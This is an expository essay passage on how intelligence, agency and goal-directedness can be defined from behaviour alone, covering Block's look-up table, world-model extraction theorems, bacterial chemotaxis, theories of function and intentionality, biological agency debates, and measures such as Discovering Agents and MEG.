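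Shieber's argument supports the test but not the behavioural definition of intelligence, because it relies on a limit to the machine's storage, which isn't part of its behaviour. A judge can, however, know without opening the machine that it is smaller than the universe. Shieber says that he has only removed Block's objection and that the test could still fail for some other reason.

### Requiring compression

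The definition could instead exclude memorisation directly. Legg and Hutter report a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a machine taking the Turing test should also have a compressed representation of the subject matter. Dennett similarly suggested to Block that an intelligent system must produce sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Shieber's version forbids storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He defends this limit as a precise way of saying that the system hasn't memorised its replies.

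Block mainly answers that this gives up the behavioural definition, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. An example from arithmetic shows that he is right. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers below a million has 10^12 entries, while a few lines of code can calculate any of them. The outputs of both follow the same short rule, so their behaviour is equally compressible, and we would have to inspect the machines to tell which one had stored the answers. Dowe and Hajek accept this, since they call their extension of the test "non-behavioural" in the title of their 1998 paper.

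Block also finds the condition hard to state. If it requires avoiding exponential growth altogether, people may fail it, because our brains may only postpone that growth long enough to cope with ordinary life. If postponing it is enough, a table large enough for a reasonable test may pass.

Block is also unsure that a compact system would be intelligent. He imagines a robot whose computer contains a description of your psychological mechanisms and works out what you would do. The robot needs no giant table, but Block finds it far from obvious that working out your thoughts amounts to thinking them. Shieber reports that Block later felt this example went too far. Without it, the compression requirement looks fairly strong. The requirement is also a modest addition, because it doesn't favour any species or refer to what a system's states are about.

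### Why Legg and Hutter accept the table

Legg and Hutter find it worrying that a table could pass such a test, and they say the same challenge applies to their own measure. But they don't care whether a system gets a high score from a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, because either way it can solve a huge range of problems.

The challenge is as serious for Υ as they say. In their framework the total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the reward still to come after the first *m* cycles shrinks towards zero as *m* increases. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a table that copies AIXI for enough cycles can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a table would behave like an excellent learner, because its responses would depend on everything that had happened, yet nothing in the machine would change except its place in the table.

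According to Shieber, some people compare intelligence to a cold, and others compare it to fluency in Italian. Someone can have all the symptoms of a cold and still be faking, because there is no germ. But anyone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour is fluent, and it would be silly to say they were only pretending. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence like fluency, while Block and Searle treat it like a cold.

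### Extracting a model of the world from a policy

A recent theorem seems to give the behavioural side stronger support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of how probable every next state is, given each state and action. Other researchers use the term more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators and learned simulators among its meanings.

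The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- There are at least two actions, the probabilities of their results never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest one.
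- The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 80%, for example, the agent must manage at least 72%.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows such a policy can work out each probability, P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

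Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, and δ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate of that probability is off by at most about 0.07. At depth 10,001, it is off by at most about 0.007. If δ is 0.9, the robot may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 10,001 its policy must still determine the probability to within about 0.02.

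An experimenter extracts the probability by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. For instance, the robot must push the door ten times, and it succeeds either if the door opens at most *r* times or if it opens more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to one of these at the start, and its choice of action shows which.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best choice |
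| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The experimenter sees only the last column. A robot that always makes the best choice switches at 7, which it would do only if the probability of the door opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow this range. If the robot sometimes chooses badly, its switching point is less informative, so the error bound depends on δ.

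To choose the better of two doors, a robot needs to know which is more likely to open, but not how likely each is to open. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead.

They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

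McGregor and colleagues could credit any deterministic system, even a stone, with beliefs about an imagined world. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities of the real world, and a stone doesn't qualify because its behaviour doesn't depend on the goal it is given.

### Whether this answers Block

The theorem doesn't answer Block's objection, because the procedure uses only the policy. An experimenter who questioned a table of all the robot's choices would get the same answers and extract the same model. In the door example, the last column for every *r* from 0 to 10 would fit on an index card. That card would contain an estimate of how often the door opens, but nobody thinks the card understands doors. It is also too small for Shieber's limit on storage to rule it out.

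Richens and colleagues write that the agent must have *learned* the model. Their proof shows only that the policy contains the information, and a table could contain it without having learned anything. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that an agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense.

The theorem implies that whoever wrote a successful table would need accurate information about the environment, or extraordinary luck, since a table with the wrong choices would fail. So Block's machine differs somewhat from a toaster, because it holds a great deal of information about the world, though it never combines that information.

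An engineer could show the difference by tampering with the two machines. If the robot plans using a stored probability of 0.7 that a door will open, changing that number to 0.2 will change many of its choices in ways that make sense for a door that rarely opens, whereas changing one entry in the table will change only one choice. This is good evidence that the robot uses a model and the table doesn't, but the engineer has to look inside the machines to get it.

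### Goals without thought

Block's reason for denying that the table is intelligent applies less easily to whether it is an agent. Suppose a navy replaces a homing torpedo's steering circuit with a table that gives a rudder position for every possible sequence of sounds. The torpedo still turns whenever the ship turns. An engineer who finds the table may stop calling the torpedo clever, but the ship's captain has as much reason as before to say that it is pursuing the ship.

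Each behavioural test for goals either supports the captain's view or gives the same result for both torpedoes, because both have the same policy. Dennett's test works even better for the torpedo with the table. Its mechanism is an enormous list that contains no short rule, so describing the torpedo by its goal simplifies the description far more than it did when a simple circuit moved the rudder. In Shieber's terms, pursuing a goal looks more like speaking Italian than like having a cold, because the right behaviour seems to be enough.

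Searle, whose Chinese room also works by looking up symbols, would say that the torpedo only behaves as if it had a goal. That objection is about intentionality rather than intelligence, and Block argues that something can have one without the other. Words on a page have derived intentionality but no intelligence, and the same seems to be true of the machine's reply about general relativity.

Whether the machine has goals of its own is less clear. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants to go home, so the programmers write replies meant to end the conversation. One could say the goal is hers, or the programmers', and the machine only carries it out. But if the same table had come about by accident, there would be no aunt or programmers. Someone who denied that the machine was trying to end the conversation would then have to say that nobody was, even though the judge would find every new topic cut short.

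## The swimming bacterium and advantage without intention

Discussions of the torpedo's goals almost always involve what its builder wanted, whether a circuit or a table steers it. *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, has no builder, and hardly anybody thinks it has beliefs or desires. Yet it clearly does better in sugary water than in plain water. If biology can explain what "better" means here, "advantage" may have a meaning that doesn't depend on what a system wants or what a tester chooses.

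### How the bacterium finds sugar

*E. coli* is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new, largely random direction. The cell therefore can't steer towards sugar as a torpedo steers towards a ship.

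In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured how single bacteria swim, using a microscope that automatically followed each cell. The cells swam at about 14 micrometres per second. On average, runs lasted about 0.9 seconds, tumbles lasted about 0.1 seconds, and a tumble changed a cell's direction by 68 degrees. Berg and Brown then added an amino acid that attracts the bacteria, with more of it on one side than the other. Runs towards the higher concentration became longer, while runs away from it stayed about the same length.

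This is enough to move the cell in the right direction. Suppose a cell moves along a line and is equally likely to run either way after a tumble. If its runs last 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 0.9 seconds down it, one run of each kind takes it 16.8 micrometres up and 12.6 down. Including the tumble after each run, it gains 4.2 micrometres in 2.3 seconds. At that rate, it moves about 1.1 millimetres up the gradient in ten minutes, roughly 550 times its own length.

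The cell detects the gradient by comparing concentrations over time. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a related bacterium. They suddenly mixed the cells into liquid with a higher, uniform concentration of an attractant. There was no gradient to climb, but the cells hardly tumbled for a while.

When more of an attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface, the cell makes less of the signal that reverses its flagella, so it tumbles less. Enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. The number of tags therefore depends on the concentration a few seconds ago, which gives the cell a short memory. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg found in 1986 that the cell in effect compares the concentration over the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before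 it. A much longer memory would be of little use, because collisions with water molecules turn a running cell by about 90 degrees in ten seconds.

All the bacterium's swimming follows one rule, which is to tumble less while conditions are improving, so it fails Bennett's unity condition for having a goal. The bacterium also compares the present with the recent past, which is hardly the prediction that Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis requires. Yet reaching sugar benefits the bacterium in a way that a warm room doesn't benefit a thermostat.

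### Advantage from selection history

One explanation is historical. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so the heart's function is to pump. Ruth Millikan developed a more detailed historical account in 1984. On this view, *E. coli* has its receptors because ancestors that swam up sugar gradients found more food and left more descendants, so reaching sugar is to its advantage whether or not it wants anything.

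The selection account also explains why some behaviour counts as failure. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards D-fucose, a sugar that resembles the nutritious sugar galactose but that the bacterium can't use as food. Its movements would look much the same with either sugar, but only swimming towards galactose counts as a success, because only sugars the bacterium could use helped its ancestors to survive.

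This answers the presupposition objection for the word "advantage", but it relies on facts about the bacterium's ancestors, which a record of what the bacterium receives and does won't contain.

### Advantage from self-maintenance

Another explanation looks at what keeps the system in existence now. A bacterium constantly has to replace its own parts, and without food it eventually stops doing so and dies. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used this idea in 2009 to define agency by three conditions:

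- **Individuality.** The system's own activity separates it from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system itself changes how it interacts with its surroundings, at least some of the time.
- **Normativity.** It regulates this interaction by a norm that comes from its own organisation, so that what it does can succeed or fail.

*E. coli* meets the condition of individuality because its metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it. Individuality alone is not enough to make something an agent. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) defines an entity as a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable, and points out that soap bubbles fit this definition without being agents. *E. coli* also meets the condition of asymmetry because it spends energy on swimming and changes how often it tumbles, whereas a soap bubble drifts with the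 air.

Normativity is harder to judge. Sugar helps to keep the cell alive, so there is a norm by which its swimming can succeed or fail. But Adler's experiments suggest that the cell responds to what its receptors detect, not to whether it is getting food. It swims towards D-fucose, which does nothing for it, and ignores some substances it can eat. The norm therefore applies to the swimming but has little influence on it from moment to moment. Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo later simulated bacteria whose tumbling depended on their metabolism, and these would meet the normativity condition better.

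The two accounts can also differ on what is good for a bacterium. Some strains of *E. coli* make toxins called colicins that kill competing bacteria. The cell bursts to release some of these toxins. Bursting is the worst outcome if the cell's norm is to keep itself going, but it can be a success on the selection account because the cell's relatives survive to pass on the same genes.

### A duplicate and a machine

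Suppose loose molecules assemble by accident into an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell. It has no ancestors, but it runs, tumbles and digests sugar like any other cell. The philosopher Colin Allen reports in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (1995) that Millikan accepts an implication of her theory, that a human copied this way might be conscious but would at first have no beliefs or desires. By the same reasoning, the copied bacterium has no functions, so it can't succeed or fail at finding sugar. On the self-maintenance account, sugar is good for it from the start.

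Suppose engineers build a tiny battery-powered machine that runs and tumbles in the same way, to find the sugary parts of a vat. Wright's definition applies to artefacts too. The sensor is there because the engineers chose it to find sugar, so finding sugar is its function, but only the engineers benefit.

| System | Selection history | Self-maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *E. coli* | Sugar is to its advantage | Sugar is to its advantage |
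| Newly formed duplicate | Nothing is to its advantage yet | Sugar is to its advantage |
| Built machine | Its function is to find sugar, for its makers' benefit | Sugar makes no difference to it |

All three swim alike, so watching them won't reveal these differences. A tester could still distinguish the machine from the other two by removing all the sugar and other food. The bacterium and its duplicate would eventually stop swimming, while the machine would carry on until its battery ran out. No similar experiment would reveal whether a cell had ancestors. Self-maintenance is therefore the more promising basis for a behavioural definition of advantage, although confirming that a cell builds its own parts still requires looking inside.

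The machine could be redesigned to run on sugar, but its engineers would still have to replace its worn parts. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) stresses that organisms make their own chemical components and reproduce. It concludes that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency machines seem to have reflects that of their makers. This conclusion concerns what engineers are likely to achieve. On the self-maintenance account, a machine that built and repaired itself would have an advantage of its own, regardless of who started it.

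The homing torpedo shows that self-maintenance can't explain all goals. The torpedo destroys itself when it hits the ship, so it would last longer if it missed. If the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, and advantage means self-maintenance, then "achieves its goals" and "acts to its own advantage" are different definitions of intelligence.

### Whether a bacterium can be wrong

A heart that stops has failed without being mistaken about anything, so explaining failure isn't necessarily enough to explain error. If selection history can explain error as well, it may explain how a state inside an organism comes to be *about* something. Error matters here because theories that model meaning on the way smoke means fire have trouble explaining false beliefs.

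Fred Dretske examined this question in 1986 using the example of a bacterium that contains tiny magnets. It can't tolerate much oxygen, and the water near the surface contains too much. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards to the north. The magnets line the bacterium up with the field, so it swims north and down, away from the surface. Related bacteria in the southern hemisphere have their magnets the other way round. A southern bacterium moved to the north swims up to the surface and dies. A bar magnet held above the water can also make a northern bacterium swim up to the surface.

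Whether the bacterium is wrong about anything depends on what its magnets are for. If they are for indicating the direction of less oxygen, they give false information in the experiment. If they are for indicating the direction of the magnetic field, they work correctly, and the bacterium is merely unlucky. The two directions always coincided for its ancestors, so selection couldn't favour magnets that indicated one over magnets that indicated the other.

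Millikan answers by looking at how the rest of the organism uses the signal. Following their magnets helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it took them to water with less oxygen, so the signal is about low-oxygen water. This rules out the magnetic field as the signal's meaning, but the same water was also deeper and perhaps darker. Oxygen is the natural choice because it killed the bacteria that didn't reach this water, but some cases offer several equally good choices. Dretske thought that learning might fix a signal's meaning for a more complex creature. Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks when training ends and a response starts to count as a mistake.

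Millikan's theory also applies to things without minds. Allen describes acacia trees that put more tannin in their leaves and release ethylene gas when antelopes eat them. Trees up to 50 yards downwind then raise their own tannin within five to ten minutes. If this response helped earlier acacias to survive, on Millikan's theory the gas is about browsing antelopes. The gas could also be a false alarm, for instance if somebody released it from a bottle. It therefore has a kind of intentionality, but few people would call it a belief.

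Allen suggests a stricter test, in which a system must detect its own errors. A thermostat can't tell a cold room from a bent sensor. Vervet monkeys may do better. Low-ranking males treated an infant less aggressively when they could see its mother through clear glass than when she was behind a one-way mirror. The mothers could see through the mirror, and were later aggressive towards males that had behaved badly. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant, as though they suspected they were being watched. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests a test based on behaviour alone. Neither bacterium would pass it, since one keeps swimming towards useless sugar and the other follows a bar magnet to its death.

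### Dennett on where human intentionality comes from

Selection may leave some doubt about what a bacterium's magnets indicate, and Dennett argues that it leaves the same doubt about human thoughts. He starts with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and is moved to Panama, where one local coin is so like a quarter that the machine accepts both. If the new owner chose the machine because it accepts the local coin, then accepting that coin is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

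Searle and Fodor would agree about the drinks machine, because its states mean only what its users need them to mean. In Dennett's next example, which is harder for them, somebody who wants to sleep until the year 2401 builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, so it makes its own plans, some of which may go against the sleeper's interests. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, all the robot's planning derives from the sleeper's purposes. Richard Dawkins describes living bodies as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett concludes that human intentionality is derived in the same way, with natural selection as its source.

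An opponent can reply that selection has no intentionality to pass on. A shopping list means milk because the shopper was already thinking about milk, whereas genes and natural selection don't think. Dennett admits that it seems embarrassing to derive real intentionality from something that only behaves *as if* it had purposes. He answers that selection can favour hearts because they pump blood rather than because of their rhythm, without representing either. This shows that a process can be sensitive to reasons without having thoughts, but not that such sensitivity is enough to produce a thought about milk. Anyone who thinks the acacia's alarm is unlike a belief will probably remain unconvinced.

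The argument weakens one reason for denying that machines have goals of their own, because if originating in something else's "purposes" disqualified a robot, it would also disqualify people.

### Whether biologists need the word "agent"

Some biologists think organisms have an agency that mechanistic science has neglected. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) traces the neglect to the 17th century, when people began to treat organisms as clockwork that God or mechanical forces had set in motion. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply with a biological version of the redundancy objection, arguing that the idea explains nothing and has produced no useful experiments.

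DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other depends on mental representations of goals, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have. They see no third kind, shared by yeast, ferns and mammals, that biologists would need agency to explain.

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that a goal explains behaviour only if scientists can detect the goal apart from the behaviour. Otherwise, if a stem cell fails to develop and dies, we could say that dying was its goal. Saying that an organism aims to heal its wounds also doesn't predict when healing will fail, whereas the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell growth can explain both success and failure. They also quote the philosopher of biology Okasha, who says that a process's behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal.

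DiFrisco and Gawne give *E. coli* as an example. The bacterium uses glucose first, but when glucose is scarce and lactose is present, it switches on a group of genes for digesting lactose. A biologist could call this a choice, but they prefer to describe it as the behaviour of a system with more than one stable state, because that description connects it with tested theory. Nobody thinks a heated liquid is choosing when it switches between stable patterns of flow.

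Quanta Magazine (2026) reports DiFrisco's worry that talk of agency throughout biology attributes a hidden self-awareness to all life. It also quotes the milder complaint that such talk is "really just a gloss on something that science has always known". In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that anyone who claims mechanisms and selection can't explain agency needs strong evidence, but objects that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen a broad target. A biologist can find the word "agent" useful without making that claim.

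Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations by goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they also carry risks. This familiar defence, that talk of goals saves effort, doesn't meet Fulda's standard in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, under which agency must be indispensable to an explanation.

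The dispute also depends on what "agent" means. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes a range of meanings that Okasha set out. At one end, an agent is anything whose action has an internal source, which would include a clock with a spring. At the other, an agent's activity expresses a prior mental intention, which excludes the bacterium.

Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) offers a better reason to use the word. He argues that it makes sense to call an organism an agent if its evolved traits work together towards a single end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. In *E. coli*, the receptors help the cell reach sugar, the lactose genes help it digest one kind of sugar, and the repair enzymes keep its DNA intact, all of which help it survive and reproduce. No simple rule covers all these traits in the way that one covers the swimming.

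Unity of purpose can break down, so it isn't true of every organism by definition. Some *E. coli* cells carry a plasmid, a small extra loop of DNA, that makes both a poison and an antidote. The antidote decays faster than the poison. A daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid soon runs out of antidote, and the poison kills it. Killing these daughters helps the plasmid spread. The poison would be hard to understand if we described the cell as an agent with one goal.

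DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all this, since they allow talk of agency as an explicit metaphor for selection. Okasha's condition still gives the metaphor some content, because it identifies a fact about how traits fit together that explaining each trait separately would leave out. But this fact doesn't help predict the bacterium's next tumble, because the sugar concentration, the chemistry of the receptors and an allowance for chance already give the best possible prediction.

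### Sorting numbers

If biologists can describe a bacterium's behaviour in terms of goals, perhaps they can do the same for a few lines of code. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) tried this in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, using programs that put numbers in order as a simple model of how cells arrange themselves in a growing body. They define a goal as an end state that a system can reach, at least some of the time, despite various obstacles.

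Normally, one central program sorts the whole list. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they call a cell, its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. They also froze some cells, which then never started a swap. When the other cells could still move the frozen ones, bubble-sort lists with one frozen cell ended with no errors in 100 runs, and those with three ended with an average of 2.64 errors. By the definition above, sorted order is the list's goal, but it isn't to the list's advantage, because the list has no selection history of its own and being in order doesn't help it continue to exist.

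Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that the lists show "delayed gratification", the ability to move away from a goal to gain more later. They measure progress by Sortedness, the percentage of cells larger than the cell before them, with the first cell counted as in order. If Sortedness falls and then rises, their index is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall. A fall of 4 points and a rise of 10 gives (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5.

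A random process also moves backwards at times, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the index rose when there were obstacles. For bubble sort, it rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. For a version of insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They find these results remarkable because none of the rules includes an instruction to go backwards, and no cell checks whether its moves have helped.

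Whether the list goes backwards depends on the measure of progress. Another measure is the number of pairs, neighbouring or not, in which the larger number comes first. The table shows four cells under the bubble-sort rule, none of them frozen.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

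Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so the index is 1. But the number of pairs in the wrong order falls at every step. This is true of every swap in the bubble and insertion versions, with or without frozen cells, because each swap corrects one neighbouring pair and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged. By this measure, the list never moves away from sorted order, so it doesn't show delayed gratification.

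Even if Sortedness is the right measure, the backward step doesn't depend on any later gain. A child who learns that waiting won't bring a second marshmallow has no reason to keep waiting. A similar test on the list 2 4 1 3 is to fix the 2 and the 3 in place. The 4 and the 1 still swap. Sortedness drops from 75% to 50% and stays there, because no cell can make another move.

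## Language-model agents and tests that change the environment

Fixing two cells in place shows whether the sorting list would step back even when no later gain follows. An observer can't tell this from ordinary runs, because a later gain follows every backward step in them.

Watching a system is often inconclusive because the things that might explain its behaviour tend to occur together, as the torpedo's target and the propeller noise did. An observer can also mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plumber's plug does. If someone widened the pipe, the plumber would fetch a bigger plug, but water would run past the rock.

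*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the rock to criticise tests that consider only what a system actually does, such as the one in "Agents and Devices". It also points out that comparing description lengths doesn't work for very simple choices. If a system only ever goes left or right, its behaviour already has a very short description, and describing it in terms of a goal can't make that any shorter.

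### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not change its behaviour if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

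0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. An experimenter can change where the cheese usually is, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chose.

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Better choice |
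| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Under the first row's conditions, a mouse that seeks cheese behaves the same as a mouse that always turns right. The two behave differently when the cheese is moved. A mouse that heads for the side where the cheese usually is would pass that test but make the wrong choice on the slippery ice. Only a mouse that takes account of what its choices lead to makes the right choice in all four rows.

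The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, the mouse's choice can't show whether it would adapt to the move. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine making the same change in every trial until the mouse's behaviour settles. They treat the rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is, as variables that an experimenter can set, and the mouse's way of choosing as another variable. If changing the ice or the cheese's usual place changes how the mouse chooses, they draw an arrow from the changed variable to the mouse's way of choosing. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions aim at.

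This definition excludes the stone in the field without ranking goals by simplicity. McGregor and colleagues could construct an imaginary world in which lying still was the only optimal policy, but the stone would also lie still in worlds where that was a bad policy. The definition doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, however. A mouse that hates cheese and avoids it sensibly would also adapt when the cheese moved, and it would behave exactly like a mouse that loves cheese but always does the opposite of what would get it cheese. The test shows that the mouse's choices depend on their consequences for getting cheese, but it doesn't establish what the mouse wants.

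An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the temperature drops to 19 degrees, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. A homing torpedo with its rudder wired backwards would similarly keep turning away from the ship.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say the same about programs trained by reward. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. By the same reasoning, a bacterium that swam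 towards a sugar that had become poisonous would fail the test on its own, but a population evolving over many generations might pass.

A test that changes the environment is behavioural for a system that learns during its lifetime, because the experimenter only changes the system's inputs and records what it does. A look-up table with an entry for every series of trials would therefore pass too. But the more generous verdict on a thermostat depends on its history, which isn't part of its behaviour.

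### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later helped to develop a different measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). That paper objects that the earlier method depends on how a researcher labels the variables. If the cheese's location is labelled a rule of the situation, the method finds an agent, but if it is labelled an ordinary event, the method finds none, even though the mouse and the cheese are the same. The paper also aims for a score that allows for degrees of goal-directedness.

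Their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is based on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it helps to predict behaviour. It compares predictions based on a goal with blind guessing:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of the expected value of Σ [log π′(D) − log(1/n)], summed over the system's decisions.

- π is the system's actual policy, and D is the action it takes at each decision.
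- n is the number of actions available, so 1/n is the probability that a blind guess gives to each.
- π′ is a prediction based on the goal. For every level of success a policy could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how good it is at pursuing it. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts best.

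Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns probability 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Assigning 0.5 to each direction scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum for a single two-way choice, which is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

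These numbers measure evidence. If the first mouse moves towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten, its moves are about seven times as probable under the cheese-seeking prediction as under blind guessing. If the second mouse does so in all ten, its moves are 1,024 times as probable.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0 for every goal, because the best prediction of its behaviour is an even chance each way, which is no better than the blind guess. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score, as in the similar case that Alexander and Hutter discuss.

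MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. In 30% of moves, wind pushes it up one extra square. It receives 10 points in the goal, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. They made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy each time. They also used a neural network to search for any goal, defined by positions on the grid, that predicted the policy well.

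| Squares in the goal | MEG for the goal used to create the policy | MEG for the goal found by searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it than reaching a small one, so the middle column falls in every row except the last, where it rises slightly. The right-hand column stays high because an optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting only of those squares predicts its moves better than the full goal does. The values in that column are only minimums, because the search can miss the best goal. It did so in the first row, where the real goal scores higher than the one the search found.

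In the last row, the goal that predicts best is narrower than the one the policy was created to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues know the intended goal because they chose it, but an observer who had to infer it from the scores would choose the narrower one. That observer would predict the policy's behaviour very accurately as long as nobody blocked the nearest squares.

The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its goal can be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about something else, such as where the system ends up. Even then, the researcher has to decide which options a stone has. The stone gets the maximum score for the goal of staying where it is if the researcher assumes it could have moved, but it scores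 0 if its only option is to lie still, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

A score can also be misleadingly low if the system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, not as evidence that there are none. They also warn that the score covers only the conditions in which it was measured. They suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, may separate real goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

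### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Engineers call it an agent when other software carries out the actions it writes and sends back the results. MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring such a model for goals about its own text would not be very informative. Researchers instead give it a task in which its actions affect something outside the conversation, even if only a simulation.

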